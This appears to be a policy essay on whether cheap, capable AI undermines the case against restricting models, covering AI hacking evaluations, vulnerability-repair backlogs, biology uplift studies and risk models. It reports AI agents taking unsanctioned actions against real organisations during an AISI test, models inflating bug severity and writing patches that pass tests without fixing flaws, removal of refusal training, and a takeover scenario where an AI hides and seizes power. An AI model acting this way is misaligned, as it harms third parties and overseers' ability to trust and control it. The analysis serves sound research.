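Developers most want to fix the general failures that held gpt-oss back in 2025, because those failures also affect their paying customers. By the following summer, developers had made substantial progress. UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, with 32 steps from first access to full control. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

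The network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately included a way in. AISI also cautions that the number of steps a model completes doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Even so, an open-weight model could now carry out a long attack by itself at least occasionally.

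Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how closely an attacker's costs depend on developers' ordinary commercial goals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes more training across hundreds of fields, after which the company's score for long programming projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. In one demonstration, the model completed 167 assignments to build a simulated walking human, and when one approach failed, it looked for the cause instead of trying the same thing again. The company chose this single example, but it shows the kind of persistence that gpt-oss lacked. An attacker who downloads the model gets that persistence without paying for any of the training.

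This supports the claimed symmetry fairly well for reliability. It also means we can take only temporary reassurance from Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that badly designed agents will be more ineffective than dangerous.

Slow progress on alignment would have drawbacks too, because an unreliable offensive tool can harm people its operator never meant to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from its own laboratory. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. Some of the agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, as an attacker would, but it also had a security team watching for trouble.

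A criminal gang would probably watch its agent less carefully. If it sent the agent to lock one company's files, the agent might also lock those of a hospital that shared a supplier. A gang that wants a ransom without police attention has some reason to avoid such tools, but a group that wants to do as much damage as possible does not. If alignment is hard, deliberate attacks would therefore be less likely to succeed, but some of the failures would accidentally harm other people.

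### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, suggest that aligning a model well may make it easier to corrupt. They reason that a model cannot recognise good conduct without recognising bad conduct, and that training it to be harmless sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned. The sharper and more separate the distinction, the easier it may be for an adversary to switch the model's behaviour from good to bad while leaving its knowledge and fluency intact.

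Their article is an opinion piece that illustrates the idea with examples but does not test it. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, and the model kept its general ability afterwards. This fits the paradox, because gpt-oss had gone through extensive safety training. But models with much weaker safeguards are also easy to misuse, so this result doesn't show that the safety training made gpt-oss easier to change.

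*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jan Betley and others, who found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. This suggests that models store something like a general distinction between good and bad conduct, and that a small amount of training can shift a model from good to bad. Betley and colleagues did not set out to measure whether better-aligned models need less training to make that shift.

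In two other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, however, removing toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. This may be because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. If so, West and Aydin are right that knowledge of good and knowledge of bad go together, but knowledge of bad can protect a model as well as make it vulnerable. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people, and not to precise facts, such as how to handle a virus. That would explain why filtering worked so much better in their own experiment.

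To test the paradox properly, researchers would need to give copies of one model different amounts of alignment training, then measure how much effort it takes to turn each copy to destructive ends. Without such results, the paradox is only a plausible hypothesis.

The paradox would also matter less for attacks than its name suggests. A model's reluctance is already the easiest obstacle for an attacker to overcome, so making it easier still would change little. An attacker also needs a model that obeys him, and one that had become broadly malicious might deceive him as readily as anyone else. The paradox is more worrying for propaganda, where the aim is to produce material that expresses the reversed values.

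### Where attackers and developers differ

Attackers have a clear advantage over legitimate developers because they have fewer people to satisfy. A company's model must be useful to millions of customers, refuse dangerous requests, avoid harming strangers and keep the company from being sued, while an attacker's model only has to do what the attacker wants. Aligning a model to destructive ends is therefore a smaller task than aligning one responsibly, even where the technical problem is the same.

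Most of the other differences favour defenders. The most reliable models are usually closed, so an attacker has to use them through the company that hosts them, which can monitor his account and ban him. To avoid this, he has to use a model some months behind the best. In the summer of 2026, such a model completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best model.

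Failed attempts are also a bigger problem for an attacker who needs to stay hidden than for a business, which can let an agent try a task repeatedly under supervision until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws in private, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. This protection depends on whether anyone is monitoring the system, and many schools and small hospitals have nobody to do it.

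The cost of turning a capable model to destructive ends differs most between attacks on computers and attacks that require physical work. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people rarely write down. A better model can supply more of the written knowledge and perhaps some of the know-how, but it cannot provide a controlled pathogen or give an inexperienced person manual skill. By contrast, an agent can break into a company's network entirely through a computer, so cheaper reliable agents make the whole attack cheaper.

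## Have defences outside the model kept pace with AI-assisted attacks?

Easier attacks do more harm only if defences fail to improve as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against hacking to improve. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that powerful AI tends to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them. The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. AI has made defenders very good at finding flaws, but repairs have fallen far behind.

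### Worms, bug bounties and fuzzers

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim on the history of the internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, were a new kind of attack and did billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Software companies built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, improved how they distributed fixes, and paid outsiders to report flaws (bug bounties).

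Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is fuzzers, free bug-finding tools that came to be used mainly for defence. They reason that society has already adapted to one jump to "superhuman" bug-finding, so it may not need extraordinary measures to adapt to another.

In their account, attackers briefly had such an advantage during the earlier transition that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

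The fuzzer comparison is weak because a fuzzer typically finds an input that crashes a program, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is useful for an attack, while language models can increasingly do both. Fuzzers helped defenders because the people who ran them could usually fix the code, and the security industry paid for much of the work. Whether AI helps defenders in the same way depends on whether they now have the money and staff to make repairs.

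### Project Glasswing's head start

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start in finding flaws in important software. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic expanded the project. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security workers and created three tiers of access.

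Glasswing used a temporary restriction to allow time for building resilience, combining two policies that Narayanan and Kapoor usually contrast. They call the project important but insufficient. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the restriction could not provide much time. On that estimate, attackers could expect a downloadable model of similar ability between August and November.

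Outsiders can see only part of what defenders did with those months. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing how they found the flaws. But Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a running count. The German site KIberblick set out the figures for 2 November in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026):

| Stage | Number |
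|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers had released a fix | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck used the lowest count of fixes, 217, in its harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) covered the review for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, contrasting the 217 fixes with the thousands of flaws reported. KIberblick objects that 629 is the fairer count, because it includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and KIberblick runs a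 small AI bug-finding service, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

Even on the more generous count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic did much better with its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's claim to have fixed more than 18,000 security issues there. The two sets of issues may not be comparable, but we would expect this contrast if staff and authority matter more than the ability to find flaws. Volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time don't have engineers they can order to repair it, as Anthropic does.

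### Why repairs fall behind

A model's finding is only a candidate until someone has confirmed it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidates in six months but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic's ledger gained 11,813 findings (about 215 a day) and 15 fixes (about two a week) between 8 September and 2 November. Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches, so the true rate of repair was probably higher, but nowhere near 215 a day.

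Checking is slow partly because models overstate their findings. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw among them. Of 34 later reports that the curl project published, it rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck.

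Anthropic's new service lets projects opt in to unchecked reports, and it has sent nearly 5,000 of them. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by moving the work of checking to maintainers. KIberblick's service instead verified each of 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample covers only 15 projects, but it suggests that fewer, well-documented reports may produce more fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

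False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can automatically try a hundred doubtful findings and keep the one that works, but a maintainer who ignores the doubtful ones may miss the one that matters.

AI can also write the repairs, but not yet dependably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Because the researchers chose difficult flaws, the result is weak evidence about simple repairs, and newer models have come out since. It does explain why maintainers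 cannot accept a fix that arrives with a vulnerability report without checking it.

Delay is becoming more dangerous because other people with AI can find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Someone else had probably reported many of those flaws first, and an attacker could have found them independently too. In response, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the normal wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The shorter deadlines begin in 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

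The change is reasonable if attackers would find the flaw anyway, since users can then at least take precautions. But it gives an overloaded maintainer a third of the time to write a fix, and if he misses the deadline, publishing the flaw helps attackers who had not found it.

### PHP2Shell

After a maintainer releases a fix, everyone who runs the software still has to install it. The most prominent case of 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

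Word of PHP2Shell leaked early, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts, and many people feared attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

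The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. Without anyone restricting the models, AI helped people who reported the flaws, and the developers repaired software that runs much of the web. The attacks on the decoys also show that, within five days of the fix, someone had a working attack against any similar unpatched site.

The lack of reported mass attacks would show that the defence worked only if the reason was that website owners updated quickly. The attack may instead have been hard to repeat on ordinary sites, or attackers may have chosen a few valuable targets and stayed quiet. The precautions also depended on resources. The BBC has engineers who can limit access to its site overnight, but a school whose website a contractor built years ago may not know that the site uses PHP.

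### The hardest test network

Installing every fix may not be enough against the most capable models. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger protections than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

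| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models worked without human help and did original research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. But several conditions made the task easier, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports:

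- The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.
- The computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack.
- One of Windows's built-in protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent fixes.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so it is a poor model of most companies' networks, though not necessarily an easier target. A real company may have better monitoring from its cloud provider, but may also have an old server that nobody remembers to update.

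The absence of defenders probably matters most. The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. At evading detection it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. The models had therefore improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and an agent that spends 15 hours inside a network gives an alert security team many chances to notice it. Neither evaluation shows how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against such a team.

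Defenders can buy the same 15 hours of work. For $168, a hospital could in principle have a model attack its network and report how it got in, which is the kind of testing that Narayanan and Kapoor want for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. The model's price is now the smallest part of the cost, because the hospital would also need access to a model without the usual safeguards, someone to supervise it, and staff to act on the report.

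Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attacks grew more slowly than the discovery of flaws, at least at first. In September 2026, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. He said AI had made it possible to exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, though it had not produced new ways to attack. Exploitation had still not risen as fast as the discovery of flaws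 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining agent software designed for authorised security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked.

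This report supports the normal-technology view that ordinary defences work against AI, since an organisation that had dealt with known weaknesses would have stopped these attacks. It also gives critics of that view some evidence because, unlike in the history of fuzzers, criminals took up a tool that its makers had intended for defenders. The free availability of fuzzers helped defenders partly because they made better use of them than attackers did, and that advantage is not guaranteed with AI tools.

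Counts of software flaws are similarly mixed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of flaws, or roughly 1,400. If the share was the same in 2025, when the total was less than half as large, organisations now have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, which is some evidence that finding a flaw and reporting it to its maintainer does not usually lead criminals to exploit it.

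Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders because attackers can use it more freely. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker may not care if an AI agent tries something risky and crashes the victim's computers. A hospital has to proceed slowly, because letting an agent reconfigure its network could cut doctors off from patient records.

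This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. Slow adoption makes them less worried about employment, but it also delays the defences their safety argument relies on.

The delay is longest where money and staff are short. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. Glasswing helps these organisations only indirectly, when a supplier fixes its product and someone installs the new version. It cannot replace a shared password or an obsolete computer. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor propose extending bug bounties beyond technology companies' products and publicly funding security tests. These measures would address the right organisations,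 but they only find flaws. Unless the money also pays for people to fix them, a school will get the same kind of backlog that open-source maintainers already have.

### Biology

A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and delicate physical work, and Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at those points. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, tracking access to dangerous materials, using AI to assess the risks of new compounds, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

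Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate purpose. AI may improve this screening by recognising dangerous sequences that a simple comparison would miss.

US law is stricter about pathogens and toxins than about DNA orders. Laboratories must register with the government before they may hold pathogens and toxins on an official list. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) told organisations with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A presidential order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The framework did not bind private buyers without that funding or require every supplier to screen. An incomplete rule still makes an attack harder, but a determined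 attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Two studies published in early 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The assisted beginners also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

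*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little experience attempted tasks like those in ordinary virus research. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. Their range of uncertainty ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

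Together, the studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that physical skill is a real barrier and that information is only part of the problem, but they don't show that the barrier is permanent. Only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the series in the laboratory study, so it could have missed a considerable effect. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than those of December 2026. And they were beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skill and may lack only specialised knowledge.

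### What a quiet year proves

The absence of a disaster is much better evidence in cybersecurity than in biology. Computers are attacked every day, so a change in the balance between attack and defence shows up within months, as it did for the NCSC between September and November. Serious biological attacks are so rare that a year without one provides almost no evidence about whether the risk has changed. If AI doubled the annual chance of an attack from 2% to 4%, the chance of a year without one would fall only from 98% to 96%, so years could pass without an attack even though the risk had doubled.

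In software, there has been no disaster, and there is also direct evidence of defensive work. Large companies are repairing flaws at record rates, and Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. There is a good case that these companies are keeping pace, though nobody knows how many flaws remain. Open-source maintainers are falling behind, according to Anthropic's own figures. Organisations that depend on other people's software are in the weakest position, and the rise in attacks since September suggests that some are already losing ground to methods they could have blocked.

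In biology, the best evidence of defence is that beginners with AI still failed at laboratory work in 2025. That shows more about how hard the work is than about how strong government defences are. DNA screening and controls on materials may be effective, but a year without an attack cannot show that they are. Experts would have to test them by placing suspicious orders under supervision and counting how many suppliers refuse.

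## Does the rejection of nonproliferation hold if destructive use is cheap?

The evidence from 2026 can't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject nonproliferation, so their critics also argue from what would be possible with cheap AI that follows instructions. Developers are getting better at making agents follow long instructions, attackers can remove the training that makes a downloaded model refuse, and capable models reach the public within months. If this continues, people with destructive aims will have capable AI to help them, and downstream defence will be the main obstacle they face.

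### What the thesis already grants

Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of these premises. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that motivated adversaries "can train their own AI tools" for attacks. They also say a resilient society must be able to absorb shocks such as the sudden release of an open-weight model or the theft of a closed one. But they reach the opposite conclusion to their critics. They argue that if attackers will have powerful AI whatever governments do, making models useless for finding software flaws deprives only defenders of that ability.

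Showing that destructive alignment is cheap doesn't refute the thesis. The critics also need to argue that published models give destructive tools to more people than police and intelligence services can watch. These services can watch a few dozen well-funded groups, but not everyone who owns a good computer. A state or a large criminal organisation may be able to train its own tools, but a small cult or a lone fanatic has to use what other people publish.

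Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of very advanced AI is the power it gives people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes control. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that mistake by treating misuse separately, but they can't rebut his argument with their claim that superintelligence is incoherent.

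In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a tradeoff between these two dangers for future AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. If such a system did not share its operators' goals, it might take power for itself. If it did share their goals, they could use it to subjugate everyone else, which they could not do with a system that ignored their wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

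Their argument only partly supports restriction. One of the disasters they fear is caused by a small group with a monopoly on aligned AI, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated power. Letting fewer people have such a system lowers the danger from fanatics but raises the danger from those who still have it.

### If mass destruction were easy

The best-known argument about the number of potential attackers comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines that making a nuclear weapon had required only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, rather than enriched uranium. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but other people would have rediscovered the method. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

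Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating globally. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the few people who would cause such destruction even at great personal sacrifice the "apocalyptic residual". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

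The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how destructive it is. Bostrom expects that most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. He expects that civilisation would collapse within a few years if they could instead build a pathogen capable of killing billions after a single release. The same amount of help from AI could therefore be tolerable in one field and disastrous in another.

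Bostrom gives advocates of AI nonproliferation less support than they might expect. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since people can rediscover what a government suppresses. He is more hopeful about controlling rare materials and equipment, and suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Narayanan and Kapoor favor similar controls. For the worst inventions, however, Bostrom finds no general protection except intensive policing. He describes a society in which everyone wears a device that continuously sends video and sound to computers, which scan them for signs of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that enforcing nonproliferation would push governments toward this kind of surveillance.

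The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. It is fair to ask for data, because people often assert such a trend without measuring it. But we can't learn much from past data about a technology that would break the old pattern.

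Seth Herd applied a similar argument to AI itself in an online essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first human-level AI systems to follow their operators' instructions, because this is easier than giving them good values and because the people in charge will prefer it. He doubts that any of those people will manage to stop everyone else from building such systems. More and more people will then, he argues, control AI that can improve itself, until one of them tells it to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

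Readers of Herd's essay argued that if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first developer should also be able to stop its rivals, which Herd thinks would be difficult. He answered that such an action could succeed and still be bloody and dangerous. Another reader doubted that attackers have so great an advantage in any field except perhaps biotechnology. After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a handful of governments held such systems. He hoped those governments would agree to stop others from building them.

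If Herd's premises were true, his argument would defeat the case against nonproliferation, because each new holder of sufficiently powerful AI would be another potential conqueror. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI could become powerful enough for conquest. Without that premise, Herd's argument leaves only the ordinary question of whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more.

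### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program contains V flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, with each side searching at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

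A × (V − D) / V

In a program with ten flaws, if the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker has an average of 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, and later help defenders, because both sides find mostly the same ones.

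This is good support for Narayanan and Kapoor's long-term optimism about cybersecurity, and it also explains why the way there may be rough. But the model assumes that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In 2026, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The formula can take account of this if defenders repair only a fraction f of what they find:

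A × (1 − f × D / V)

When the repair rate f is less than one half, the later phase that favours defenders never arrives, and better tools on both sides keep increasing the attacker's supply of usable flaws. At a repair rate of one in eight, if attacker and defender both find all ten flaws, the attacker can still use almost nine. A backlog at one moment doesn't establish a permanent repair rate, and criminals exploit only a small share of known flaws. Still, the calculation shows that giving everyone better tools for finding flaws won't by itself produce the advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because someone also has to pay for repairs.

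Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect the balance to shift towards the defender in every kind of conflict. When a ship uses missiles to stop incoming missiles, they think larger numbers on both sides probably keep favouring the attacker, because a defender can't fill the whole sky with interceptors. They left attacks with pathogens for later work. Making a vaccine for each possible virus would face a similar problem, since attackers could choose a virus that nobody had prepared for. Clean air and good masks would be closer to the software case, because they protect against many viruses.

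### A simple model of many attackers

A small calculation shows why the number of attackers matters so much. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose N people or groups have the means to attempt a catastrophic attack. Each attempts one in a given year with probability a, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The chance that a particular actor succeeds in a particular year is then as, and the chance of at least one success in T years is:

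1 − (1 − as)^(NT)

Suppose each actor has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting destructive use (a = 0.001), each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s = 0.01), and the period is ten years (T = 10). With 1,000 actors, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. With 100,000 actors, it is about 99.995%. Defenders would have to cut the success rate a hundredfold, from one attempt in 100 to one in 10,000, to bring the chance back to 9.5%.

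The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used an equation of the same form to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many individuals can end it. To estimate roughly how many people might have the skill, he counted authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques over eight years, and found up to about 180,000. With the invented values of a and s above, that many people would cause almost two catastrophes a year. Catastrophes have not happened at that rate, so either the necessary technique does not exist yet or the real probabilities are far lower.

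In this calculation, deterrence lowers a and better defences lower s, but either would have to improve by as large a factor as N grows to offset the additional attackers. Modest improvements may therefore achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people a disaster would require. If the required number could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude, halving the number of such people would prevent a disaster in only about 6% of cases, and a hundredfold reduction would prevent one in about 40%.

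Several features of the real world limit what anyone can conclude from this model:

- Every success counts equally. This suits an engineered pandemic, where one success would be intolerable, but not ransomware, which succeeds every day without destroying society. The model also ignores recovery, which is a large part of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.
- Actors are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of weapon can't work at all, and otherwise attempts succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe with 100,000 actors is now about 50%, because they all fail together if the weapon is impossible. Dependence can also increase the danger, since one successful attacker may teach others.
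- New actors may differ from the old ones. People who can attempt an attack only with AI's help may be less skilled and less committed than experts. This would lower the average values of a and s, but adding them would still not make anyone safer.
- Wider access also equips defenders. If the release of a model increases the number of capable attackers tenfold but lets defenders cut the success rate a hundredfold, the release reduces the risk.
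- Restriction may not lower N. A ban in one country changes little if developers in another publish equally capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because they think wide access improves defence enough to compensate for the additional attackers, and that restriction wouldn't keep those attackers away for long. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* supports the second claim. It concludes that controls modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer sufficient once capable models run on local hardware. Governments that restrict access may therefore face the same 100,000 capable attackers a year later.

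### What defenders can do with a delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with advocates of restriction that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks a permanent barrier would be ineffective and dangerous to freedom. She recommends preparing during the short period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer.

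Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two policy targets. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch the few developers with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice make smallpox, is much harder because that ability gets cheaper to build every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

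*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar shift of attention. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It presents adaptation as a complement to controls on development and access, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner's examples go well beyond using good AI against bad AI. Governments could plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, fund drugs that work against many viruses, and help operators of critical infrastructure rebuild their security. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the wide release of dangerous capabilities and that researchers get better at predicting them so that preparation can start sooner.

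The illustrative model can show the value of a delay. Suppose wide release would raise the number of capable attackers from 1,000 to 100,000, and defenders could cut the success rate a hundredfold after six months of work.

| Case | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, no better defence | 10 | 99.995% |
| Six-month delay, no better defence | 9.5 | 99.99% |
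| Immediate release, better defence after six months | 0.6 | 45% |
| Six-month delay, better defence ready at its end | 0.1 | 9.5% |

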